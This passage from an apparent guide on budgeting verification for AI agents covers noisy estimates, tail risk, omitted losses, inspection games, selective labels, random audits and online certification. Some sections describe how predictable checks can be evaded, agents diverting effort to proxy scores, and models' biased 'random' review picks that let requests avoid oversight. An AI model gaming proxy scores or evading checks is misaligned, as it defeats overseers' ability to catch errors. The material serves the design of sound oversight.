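The rules so far all choose the option with the lowest expected loss. An operator can apply them without arithmetic errors and still choose badly, because the estimates may be noisy, the average may hide a small chance of disaster, the calculation may leave out somebody's losses, or the party under inspection may react to the checks.

### The best-looking check is usually overrated

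Suppose an operator is choosing among three new checks for the valuable parcel. Each check saves exactly what it costs, so its true net value is 0. The operator estimates the net values from a small trial. The estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the operator picks the check with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 1.7 on average, even though the check's true net value is 0.

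Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one whose error happened to be upward. With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 30 options, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The excess is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their table gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original table listed 0.22 and zero.

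The same effect can inflate the value of a single check. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), describes an analyst who picks the better-looking option on each branch of a decision tree and then averages over the branches. A value-of-information estimate has this structure, with one branch for each possible report. Suppose 740 past parcels came from a stream in which 8% of addresses are stale, so that at *L* = 100 shipping and declining both have an expected loss of 8. A meaningless report sorts them at random into 16 groups of about 46. By chance, some groups will have few stale addresses, so shipping will look better for those groups. Choosing the better-looking decision for each group gives an average estimated loss of about 6.4, compared with about 7.6 when one decision is chosen for all the parcels. The meaningless report therefore appears to be worth 1.2, which is more than the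 price of a lookup.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind, by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. With normally distributed values and errors, the formula is

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × typical value,

where α = 1 / [1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²]. Suppose that the true net values of checks like these average 2, with a standard deviation of 2:

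| | Lookup with a long record | New reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated net value | 4 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 4 |
| α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Revised estimate | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The reviewing model looked better mainly because its estimate was more uncertain. The blogger titotal simulated this bias in *The best cause will disappoint you*, using charities split into two equal groups, one with estimation errors four times as large as the other's. Ranking by raw estimates picked a charity from the noisier group 93% of the time, and the choice of group was right only about 30% of the time. After shrinkage, it was right about 75% of the time.

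If all the errors have the same spread and the options share one typical value, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. It still matters for checks, because the operator has to decide whether even the best check is worth running.

The correction depends on the spread of true differences and the spread of errors. titotal points out that an evaluator sees only a mixture of the two, and that one who assumes independent errors will correct too much if the errors are correlated. An operator with thousands of logged cases has an advantage over someone comparing charities, because the operator can check early estimates against later results. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of the correction reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were badly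 wrong. The value of perfect information is a further safeguard, because any estimate above it, such as one above 7.2 for the valuable parcel, must be a mistake.

Selection also affects *p*, where it can do more damage. The agent ships parcels without a lookup when their estimated chance of error is lowest, so these parcels include a disproportionate share of the underestimates. If every parcel has a 5% chance of a stale address and the estimates scatter around that, the agent will ship the ones it puts below 2.2%. It expects to lose at most 2.2 on each, but loses 5 on average. Recalibrating the estimates against past outcomes, which is a form of shrinkage, would move every estimate here to 5%, and the agent would look up every address.

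### Equal averages, different disasters

Suppose an operator can let an agent either send single orders or edit the order database directly. If 3% of orders go wrong and lose 100, and 0.03% of edits corrupt the database and lose 10,000, an order and an edit each have an expected loss of 3.

| | Single orders | Database edits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3 | 3 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 60 | 60 |
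| Average loss in the worst 1% | 100 | 300 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 |

The last three rows show the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss across the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. A simpler measure, *value at risk*, is the loss that only that share of cases exceeds. For the database edits, value at risk is zero at the 1% level because 99.97% of edits do no harm. Conditional value at risk does reflect the disaster, but only if the operator chooses a small enough share of cases, and at 5% the two policies look the same.

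Minimising this measure can raise the expected loss. For the valuable parcel, looking up the address and following the report loses an average of 3.44 overall and 27.4 in the worst 5% of cases. Declining always loses 8. An operator who minimised the average of the worst 5% would always decline, more than doubling the expected loss. The same would happen with any tail narrower than about 35%.

This result comes from measuring the tail one parcel at a time. Over a thousand independent parcels, lucky and unlucky cases mostly offset each other, and the worst 5% of totals average about 4,200 with the lookup, compared with 8,000 for declining. An operator should measure the tail over the period in which it must absorb the losses, such as a budget year. Rare large losses average out much less. With 10,000 database edits a year, the operator can expect three corruptions in an average year, but about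 one year in thirty will have seven or more.

A hard limit on the probability of harm is easier to state and enforce. Wang and colleagues' gate includes one alongside its limit on expected loss. Suppose the operator forbids shipping any parcel with more than a 0.5% chance of a stale address, and the agent can run as many independent lookups as it likes. After one clean report the chance is still 1.2%, so the agent now needs clean reports to outnumber warnings by two before it ships. Wrong deliveries fall from 11 to about one per thousand parcels, but the expected loss rises from 3.19 to 3.44 per parcel. An operator who accepts that increase is acting as though a wrong delivery caused a loss of at least 126 instead of 100.

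The limit applies equally to every outcome that counts as a harm, however severe. For example, a rule against any action with more than a 0.1% chance of losing 100 or more would forbid the single orders and allow the database edits. The limit also doesn't account for an action's benefits, so an action just over it stays forbidden however valuable it is.

Expected loss can handle this case if *L* reflects how bad the loss would be. If losing 10,000 would close the business, it is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 100, so *L* should be higher than 10,000. With the right *L*, the ordinary calculation favors the single orders. The probability is still hard to estimate, however. After *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at the 95% confidence level). A thousand clean edits are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3% and an expected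 loss of 30. Lowering the upper limit to 0.03% would take about 10,000 clean edits. For harms too rare to measure, restricting what an error can damage is more dependable than multiplying a large loss by a guessed probability, because a cap on the loss works whatever the probability is.

### Losses that nobody entered

A harm left out of the calculation counts as zero. Suppose the parcel of documents, with *L* = 2, contains a patient's medical results. Delivering them to a stranger would harm the patient by 500, which the seller never considered. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.2 and ships the parcel unchecked, but the true expected loss is 50.2. With the patient's loss included, the agent should look up the address, which would reduce the expected loss to about 7.5. A better estimate of *p* would not have revealed the mistake. The coffee brand's automated judge, which had no safety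 category, made the same kind of error.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents will produce more and more work that satisfies what firms measure but fails on what they don't, because automation is getting cheaper faster than human checking. Their model is theoretical, but the mechanism requires only an incomplete list of losses and a system that optimises against it.

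A complete list of losses can still leave out who bears them. The lookup raises false alarms on 90 of every 900 good addresses. If the false alarms are spread evenly, each customer with a good address has a 10% chance of a needless refusal. If all 90 fall on the 100 customers who live on new housing estates missing from the database, the total loss is the same, but those customers can rarely place an order. Reporting losses separately for each group shows the difference.

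People also disagree about how large a loss is. The seller may put the loss from a refused order at 8 because the customer can try again, while a customer waiting for medicine may put it at 80. At *L* = 1,000, whether the lookup is worth making depends on which estimate is used. Asking a model for the number doesn't resolve the disagreement, because models also disagree, as He and colleagues found with software tasks.

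An operator who refuses to put numbers on such things still ships some parcels and declines others, and those choices imply a ratio between the losses, as the 90% confidence threshold did earlier. Leaving that ratio unstated makes it harder to challenge. Suppose an operator wants to avoid paying for lookups and sets the loss from declining at 1.3. At that value, a lookup is never worth its price, whatever the stakes. An auditor who sees the figure can check it by asking customers whether a refused order matters so little, which isn't possible if the file says only "medium risk".

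Explicit numbers look more certain than they are. When a table gives *L* as 137.4, people may argue about the decimal and forget a patient whose harm the table leaves out. Whoever fills in the table also gains power over those who bear the losses. Ranges reduce the false precision, since people need to settle a disagreement about *L* only when a threshold lies between their figures. To address the other two problems, the operator can record who set each number, who bears each loss and which harms have no number yet. If the people affected would not accept any trade for a harm, a hard limit represents their position better than a very large *L*.

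On balance, it is better to state the estimated losses explicitly, because leaving them implicit hides the same judgements. The estimates are trustworthy only to the extent that someone outside the operator's team can see and dispute them.

### When the checked party responds

When somebody gains from avoiding the checks, the chance of error depends on the checking policy. The analysis so far has assumed that it doesn't. Suppose a contractor runs a coding agent for a client and can save money by skipping a required safety test. The client can inspect each task, and an inspection always finds a skipped test in time to prevent harm.

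| | Contractor complies | Contractor skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Client inspects | Client loses 1 | Client loses 1, contractor loses 8 |
| Client doesn't inspect | Neither loses anything | Client loses 20, contractor gains 2 |

Economists call this an *inspection game*. If the client always inspects, the contractor complies and the inspections are wasted. If the client therefore stops inspecting, the contractor starts skipping tests. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with no reason to change:

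1. If the client inspects a share *x* of tasks, skipping a test gains the contractor 2(1 − *x*) − 8*x* on average. This is zero at *x* = 0.2.
2. If the contractor skips a share *y* of tests, leaving a task uninspected loses the client 20*y* on average. This equals the price of an inspection at *y* = 0.05.

The client therefore inspects 20% of tasks, and the contractor skips 5% of tests. Each rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for being caught rises from 8 to 18, the client needs to inspect only 10% of tasks, but the contractor still skips 5% of tests. Halving the price of an inspection cuts the share of skipped tests to 2.5%.

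In this outcome the client loses 1 per task, no better than inspecting everything. If the client instead makes a binding promise to inspect 21% of tasks, the contractor loses 0.1 on average by skipping a test, so the contractor complies and the client loses only 0.21 per task. The promise must be binding because every inspection looks wasteful once the contractor complies. An operator who estimated *p* from that clean record would conclude that checking was unnecessary and stop, which would bring the violations back. Software can make the promise credible by selecting tasks at random at a rate that staff can't quietly lower.

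A fixed ranking by estimated risk is the opposite of unpredictable. Suppose that, apart from any deliberate skipping, 20 tasks in every 100 have a 10% chance of an honest error, the other 80 have a 1% chance, and each error that escapes inspection loses 20:

| Policy | Inspections | Loss from honest errors, plus inspections | Tasks where skipping a test is safe for the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
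| Inspect the 20 riskiest | 20 | 36 | 80 |
| Inspect 20 at random | 20 | 64.8 | None |
| Inspect the 20 riskiest and a random fifth of the rest | 36 | 48.8 | None |

Ranking by risk is best as long as nobody exploits it. A contractor who learns the ranking can skip the test on all 80 remaining tasks, with a loss to the client of up to 1,600. Adding random inspections raises the loss by 12.8 per hundred tasks. That is worthwhile if it prevents even one skipped test. (In practice the random share should be slightly above a fifth, since at exactly 20% the contractor has nothing to lose by skipping.)

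Predictable checks can work if the party being checked gains nothing by avoiding them. The economist Robert Townsend showed this in 1979 in his model of *costly state verification*, in which a lender can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. Suppose the borrower owes 80. If the borrower pays 80, the lender doesn't audit. If the borrower claims to have less, the lender audits and takes what is there. A borrower with an income of 150 gains nothing by claiming 100, because the payment is 80 either way, and can't gain by claiming 50, because that claim brings an audit. For an AI agent rewarded for finished tasks, this means checking its claims of success, because a report of failure earns nothing and the agent has little reason to make a false one.

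These models assume that the checked party knows the odds of being caught and wants to avoid it. That assumption fits a contractor or an attacker. An AI model may not react to penalties at all within a single session, but training can have the same effect as evasion without any intent on the model's part. If training rewards outputs that pass the checks, the kinds of error that the checks never cover will survive. Random checks across the whole range of outputs limit this too, and supply unbiased data on errors.

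### When other firms share the loss

A firm that checks its own agents normally weighs what a check costs against only the losses it would bear itself. Suppose a lost parcel causes a loss of 100, of which the seller bears 20 and the recipient 80. At *L* = 20, the seller does best to ship without a lookup, and its expected loss is 2. The combined expected loss is 10, which a lookup would have reduced to 3.44. Catalini and colleagues conclude that deploying unverified agents can be rational for each firm while the risk builds up for everyone. They recommend liability rules that make the firm bear the loss, and a seller liable for the full 100 would do the lookup.

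Firms may buy too much verification as well as too little, as Pinter (2026) shows in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent whose objective is partly the firm's profit and partly a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent diverts some capacity to raising the score. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's income becomes more likely. Pinter cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of one firm's agents harming another firm. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the proxy score less rewarding.

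With computing capacity held fixed, two effects pull in opposite directions:

- Each owner judges verification at current wages. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so diversion falls by less than each owner expected. This leads firms to buy too much verification.
- Verification in one firm makes the common loss less likely for all the others, and no firm counts that benefit. This leads firms to buy too little.

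If firms share no losses, only the first effect remains, and Pinter proves that a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off. If they share losses, either effect can be larger, so the model doesn't establish whether firms verify too much or too little.

The result is clearer for how firms divide their spending. If each firm starts from the split it would choose for itself, moving a little money from computing capacity to verification raises welfare whenever diversion adds to a shared risk and the feedback between risk and diversion isn't too strong. Useful output doesn't fall, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Agents also divert less, and the common loss becomes less likely. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 37% of capacity before the shift.

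The parameters are illustrative, and the result covers only small shifts that all firms make together. It also assumes that verification works as intended. A government subsidy for verification might not produce the same shift, because firms could change their capacity in some other way. Pinter leaves the subsidy's effect to a separate calculation.

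## Testing whether the allocation works

A policy built from estimates can fail in use, so the operator has to test it against simpler policies. Suppose an agent handles 4,000 parcels, 1,000 of each kind below. Declining still loses 8, and a lookup still costs 1 and is right 90% of the time.

| Kind of parcel | Loss if wrong | Chance of a stale address | Net saving from a lookup, compared with shipping unchecked |
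|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, doubtful address | 20 | 40% | 2.84 |
| Valuable | 100 | 10% | 6.56 |
| Precious, reliable address | 1,000 | 1% | 7.14 |
| Cheap, reliable address | 20 | 1% | −1.68 |

Apart from the policy that declines everything, each policy here ships all unchecked parcels and ships checked ones only after a clean report:

| Policy | Lookups | Coverage | Wrong deliveries among parcels shipped | Wrong deliveries among all parcels | Good parcels held back | Loss per parcel, including lookups |
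|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0% | 100% | 8.00 |
| Never check | 0 | 100% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0% | 7.05 |
| Always check | 4,000 | 79.6% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 3.34 |
| Check a random half | 2,000 | 89.8% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 5.19 |
| Check the likeliest errors first | 2,000 | 85.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 4.70 |
| Check where the saving is largest | 2,000 | 92.8% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 5.4% | 3.63 |

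Declining everything causes no harm and has no checking cost, so its failure shows only in coverage, the good parcels held back and the total loss. The last policy causes six times as many wrong deliveries as the one above it (421 against 70) but loses 23% less, because it protects the valuable parcels. An operator who compared only error counts would therefore pick the worse of the two. The error count is still useful because it shows that 400 cheap parcels went astray. The operator may then decide that a loss of 20 doesn't account for customers who stop ordering.

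Abdaljalil and colleagues call the error rate among accepted cases *selective risk*. Multiplying it by coverage gives the error rate among all cases, provided that the cases held back end correctly. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses this product for a system that extracts facts about batteries from published datasets and sends doubtful ones to a person. If the system accepts 60% of its extractions, 5% of those are wrong, and the reviewers make no mistakes on the rest, 3% of all the facts are wrong. If the reviewers get 10% of the rest wrong, the total is 7%. End-to-end harm can also come from mistakes outside the gate, as it did in 7.03% of Wang and colleagues' episodes.

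### The policies to beat

Comparing the allocation with simple policies tests different parts of its value. A comparison with never checking shows whether the checks are worth having at all, and the robot monitors in *RESCUE* failed this test. A comparison with always checking shows what the operator gives up by skipping cases. Checking the same number of randomly chosen cases makes it possible to separate the benefit of good targeting from the benefit of checking more. A comparison with ranking by difficulty, which puts the most likely errors first, shows whether the estimates of *L* improve the allocation.

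The fifth baseline is a single fixed threshold, such as checking every address with less than 95% confidence. Here it would select the same parcels as ranking by likelihood, but on a day with more doubtful addresses it would use more lookups, so the operator should compare policies at equal budgets. Always checking beats the last policy in the table only because it has twice as many lookups. With 3,000 lookups, choosing by saving would reduce the loss to 2.92.

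Reviewing everything can be a poor policy even for preventing harm if reviewers have limited time. Jarmak cites a 2025 study in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more real problems than blanket oversight, with both at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A short trial can rank the policies wrongly. With 400 parcels instead of 4,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 precious ones has a stale address. Checking the most likely errors first would then appear to lose about 2.2 per parcel, while checking where the saving is largest would appear to lose about 3.4. The operator can reduce this problem by running the policies on the same past cases, including enough high-stakes errors, and weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

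### Outcomes that nobody observed

Those comparisons assume that the operator knows where every parcel went. In a live system, the operator knows outcomes mainly for the cases that somebody reviewed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on these *selective labels* estimates how often something happens among the cases that people chose to examine, which may be very different from how often it happens overall. Medicine has a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test, estimates of how well an earlier test works can be wrong.

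Suppose a clerk examines all 180 valuable parcels that got a warning, out of 1,000, and a random 82 of the 820 that got a clean report. The random sample contains one stale address. These are the results if the operator simply pools the 262 reviewed parcels, and if the operator weights them correctly:

| Estimate | Pooled | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels with a stale address | 34.7% | 10% |
| Stale addresses that the lookup caught | 98.9% | 90% |
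| Good addresses that the lookup flagged | 52.6% | 10% |

The weighting works because every parcel with a clean report had the same one-in-ten chance of review. Each reviewed parcel represents ten, so the single stale address counts as ten and the 81 good ones count as 810. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. Without the random sample, the operator would have seen no misses and might have concluded that the lookup was perfect.

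*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) builds this kind of audit into a system for overseeing AI models. A judge reviews every flagged answer and reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. The system makes the random draw after the answer and the flag are final and hides it from the models, so the audit can also deter evasion.

The audit has to cover both flagged and unflagged cases, since either false positives or misses may matter more. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a first audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by a Qwen model found 62 misses and 8 false positives. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's results, so the next audits went to unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about location, misses accounted for only about half of the estimated bias, and both flagged and unflagged records needed further audits.

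Testing whether the allocation works is hard unless some cases are selected for review at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers reviewers who choose cases using information that isn't in the records, such as a clerk who recognises a troublesome customer's name. In general, the data then give only a range for the true error rate. A single figure requires assuming that the records contain everything relevant to the choice and that every type of case had some chance of review. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead compares reviewers who apply different standards, but finds that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong. A random audit makes these assumptions unnecessary.

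Ordinary code should make the random draw, because language models do it badly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari told four models to send a random 1% of customer requests to human review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, where the target was about ten, three models chose none, two and four. GPT-6 Sol chose nine, but mainly by picking requests with low identifiers. In a second batch, it chose 17 of the 18 requests with the lowest identifiers and none of the other 990. Anyone who could choose an identifier could therefore avoid review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases.

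### How many cases to audit

Suppose an operator audits a random 300 of 10,000 unreviewed cases and finds no harm. If 100 of the 10,000 were harmful, each would have a 97% chance of being outside the sample, and the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.97^100, or 4.8%. So at 95% confidence, there could still be nearly 100 harmful cases, or about 1%, in line with the earlier rule of 3/*n*.

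Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes, because the audit has to rule out any error rate above the threshold *d*/*L*. With *d* = 8 and a very large number of cases, the required samples are roughly:

| Loss if wrong (*L*) | Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if none finds harm | Audits needed if one finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 36 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 370 | 590 |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 3,700 | 5,900 |

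The required sample grows in proportion to the loss. If there are only 10,000 cases, the sample can be somewhat smaller, but ruling out a single harmful case would still take 9,500 audits. Harms this rare call for restriction rather than auditing.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise harm when they see it. If they notice only 80% of harmful cases, 300 clean audits are consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1.25%. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked, the limit rises to about 7%.

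A simple random sample can also miss the cases that matter most. Jarmak warns that a group with few cases leaves wide uncertainty. If 200 of the 10,000 cases are high-stakes, a sample of 300 includes only six of them on average, and six clean audits still allow an error rate of 39%. The operator could instead audit 150 of the 200 high-stakes cases and 150 of the rest. If all the audits are clean, the high-stakes group probably has no more than two harmful cases, and the other group's rate is below about 2%. Estimates for the whole stream then need weights, because each audited case in the larger group represents about 65 cases. Finding one harmful case in that group would raise the estimated total by about 65, so light sampling makes the total very uncertain.

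### Controlling risk while the system runs

An audit of past cases tests the allocation at one point in time, but an operator may also want a rule that adjusts as results arrive. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit, α, on the share of an AI system's errors that escape review. Its simplest method audits every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the rest at a known rate, then moves the threshold after each error it finds.

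Suppose α is 10% and the spot-check rate is 5%. An error found by a spot check then raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it. Most of this difference comes from the weighting, since each spot check counts for 20 decisions.

The method makes no assumption about how errors arise, but it assumes that the auditor is always right. It keeps the share of escaped errors within (1/η + 1/γ)/*n* of α, where η is the step size for the threshold, γ is the spot-check rate and *n* is the expected number of errors. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the margin is one percentage point after 12,000 expected errors, but after 120 it is 100 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be weak when errors are rare.

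Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, control the failure rate among the answers that a system releases. Their example is a hospital whose assistant may release answers only if no more than 5% of them fail a rule-based check of doses and guidelines. The program considers 15 possible limits on a score of the model's uncertainty and keeps a running test for each:

1. The test starts with an evidence score of 1.
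2. Whenever an answer falls within the uncertainty limit, a pass multiplies the evidence score by 1 + αλ and a failure multiplies it by 1 − (1 − α)λ. Here α is the permitted failure rate, and λ is a bet that the program sets from earlier results.
3. When the evidence score is high enough, the program certifies that uncertainty limit. It then releases answers under the loosest certified limit, or releases nothing if it has certified none.

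If the true failure rate is α or more, the evidence score can't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300. Using a threshold of 300 for each of the 15 tests therefore keeps the total chance of a false certification at or below 5%. Because these limits hold throughout testing, the operator can look at the results after each answer without exceeding the 5% limit.

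Certification can be slow at strict limits. With α = 5% and no failures, the paper's formula sets the bet λ at about 0.055, so each pass raises the evidence score by only 0.28%, and certification takes about 2,060 passes. The theory also permits a larger bet that would allow certification after about 220 passes, but a single failure would then halve the evidence score. Labelled cases from before deployment can supply some of the evidence in advance.

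The guarantee is that the failure rate among released answers stays below α at all times, plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem makes this at least 80% likely. It depends on several assumptions:

- The program fixes the model and its uncertainty score before it sees each answer's result.
- Failure rates rise with the uncertainty score.
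- A certified limit stays safe. If performance may decline, the program has to restart the tests periodically, which takes about 100 to 400 answers each time.
- The automated check defines failure, so harms it can't detect don't count.

The check also has to cover answers that the system held back. Otherwise the program has no evidence for certifying looser limits and can never do so, which is the selective-labels problem again. If the operator can run the check before release, withholding every answer that fails is simpler. The method is more useful when results arrive after release, or when the check takes too many resources to run on every answer.

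Khosravi and Huo measured violations and the share of answers released. On eight sets of questions, their method had no violations in 480 simulated streams. At the limit chosen for the main comparison on each set, it released between 29% and 72% of answers. Always acting broke the limit on every set in that comparison, while one of the cautious alternatives released nothing on six of the eight. When they reordered the questions to imitate shifting conditions, their method again had no violations, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 settings. The streams repeat the same test questions in different orders, so they provide much less evidence than 480 separate deployments would.

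The program can run the check on a random subset of answers and weight the results by the sampling rate. Khosravi and Huo tried this on mathematics problems with a permitted failure rate of 40%:

| Share of answers checked | Answers before first certification | Share released | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 92.8% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 86.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 70.6% | 6 of 20 |
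| 10% | 705 | 46.7% | 6 of 20 |

Certification took about 60 to 70 checks at every rate, so checking a tenth of the answers took ten times as long as checking all of them. Twenty runs per rate are too few to tell whether violations really became more common.

### Reading the warning signs

As with the permission prompts, frequent approval can mean either that most cases are harmless or that reviewers have stopped reading them. The operator can plant bad cases to find out which. If reviewers stop 45 of 50 planted cases, the operator can safely escalate fewer cases. If they stop only seven, sending them more cases won't help.

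| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many checks never change a decision | The stakes or chance of error are outside the range where the check matters, or the system ignores its reports | Recalculate the range, then test whether a planted warning stops an action |
| Reviewers approve nearly every escalation | The agent escalates too readily, or reviewers approve from habit | Plant known bad cases |
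| Most flags are false, although the false-alarm rate is low | Harmful cases are rare: at one in 1,000, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about ten false flags for each true one | Add a second screening stage if the extra misses cost less than the false alarms it removes |
| Targeted checks do no better than random ones | The score carries little information about errors, or the estimates of *L* are wrong | Test the score separately for each type of case |
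| Errors fall but the total loss doesn't | Checks go to likely errors that do little harm | Rank cases by the loss a check would avoid |
| Harm falls along with coverage | The system is declining more cases | Count the good cases held back |
| The gate lets no harm through, but users still report it | The mistakes arise in planning, in human review or after approval | Trace each reported harm back to its source |
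| Nobody finds errors in unreviewed cases | Nobody is looking | Start a random audit |
| Savings are smaller than predicted | The operator chose the checks with the luckiest estimates | Shrink the estimates and test them on new cases |
| The Brier score of the confidence estimates worsens by more than 20% | The model or its inputs have changed | Recalibrate, and restart any running certification |
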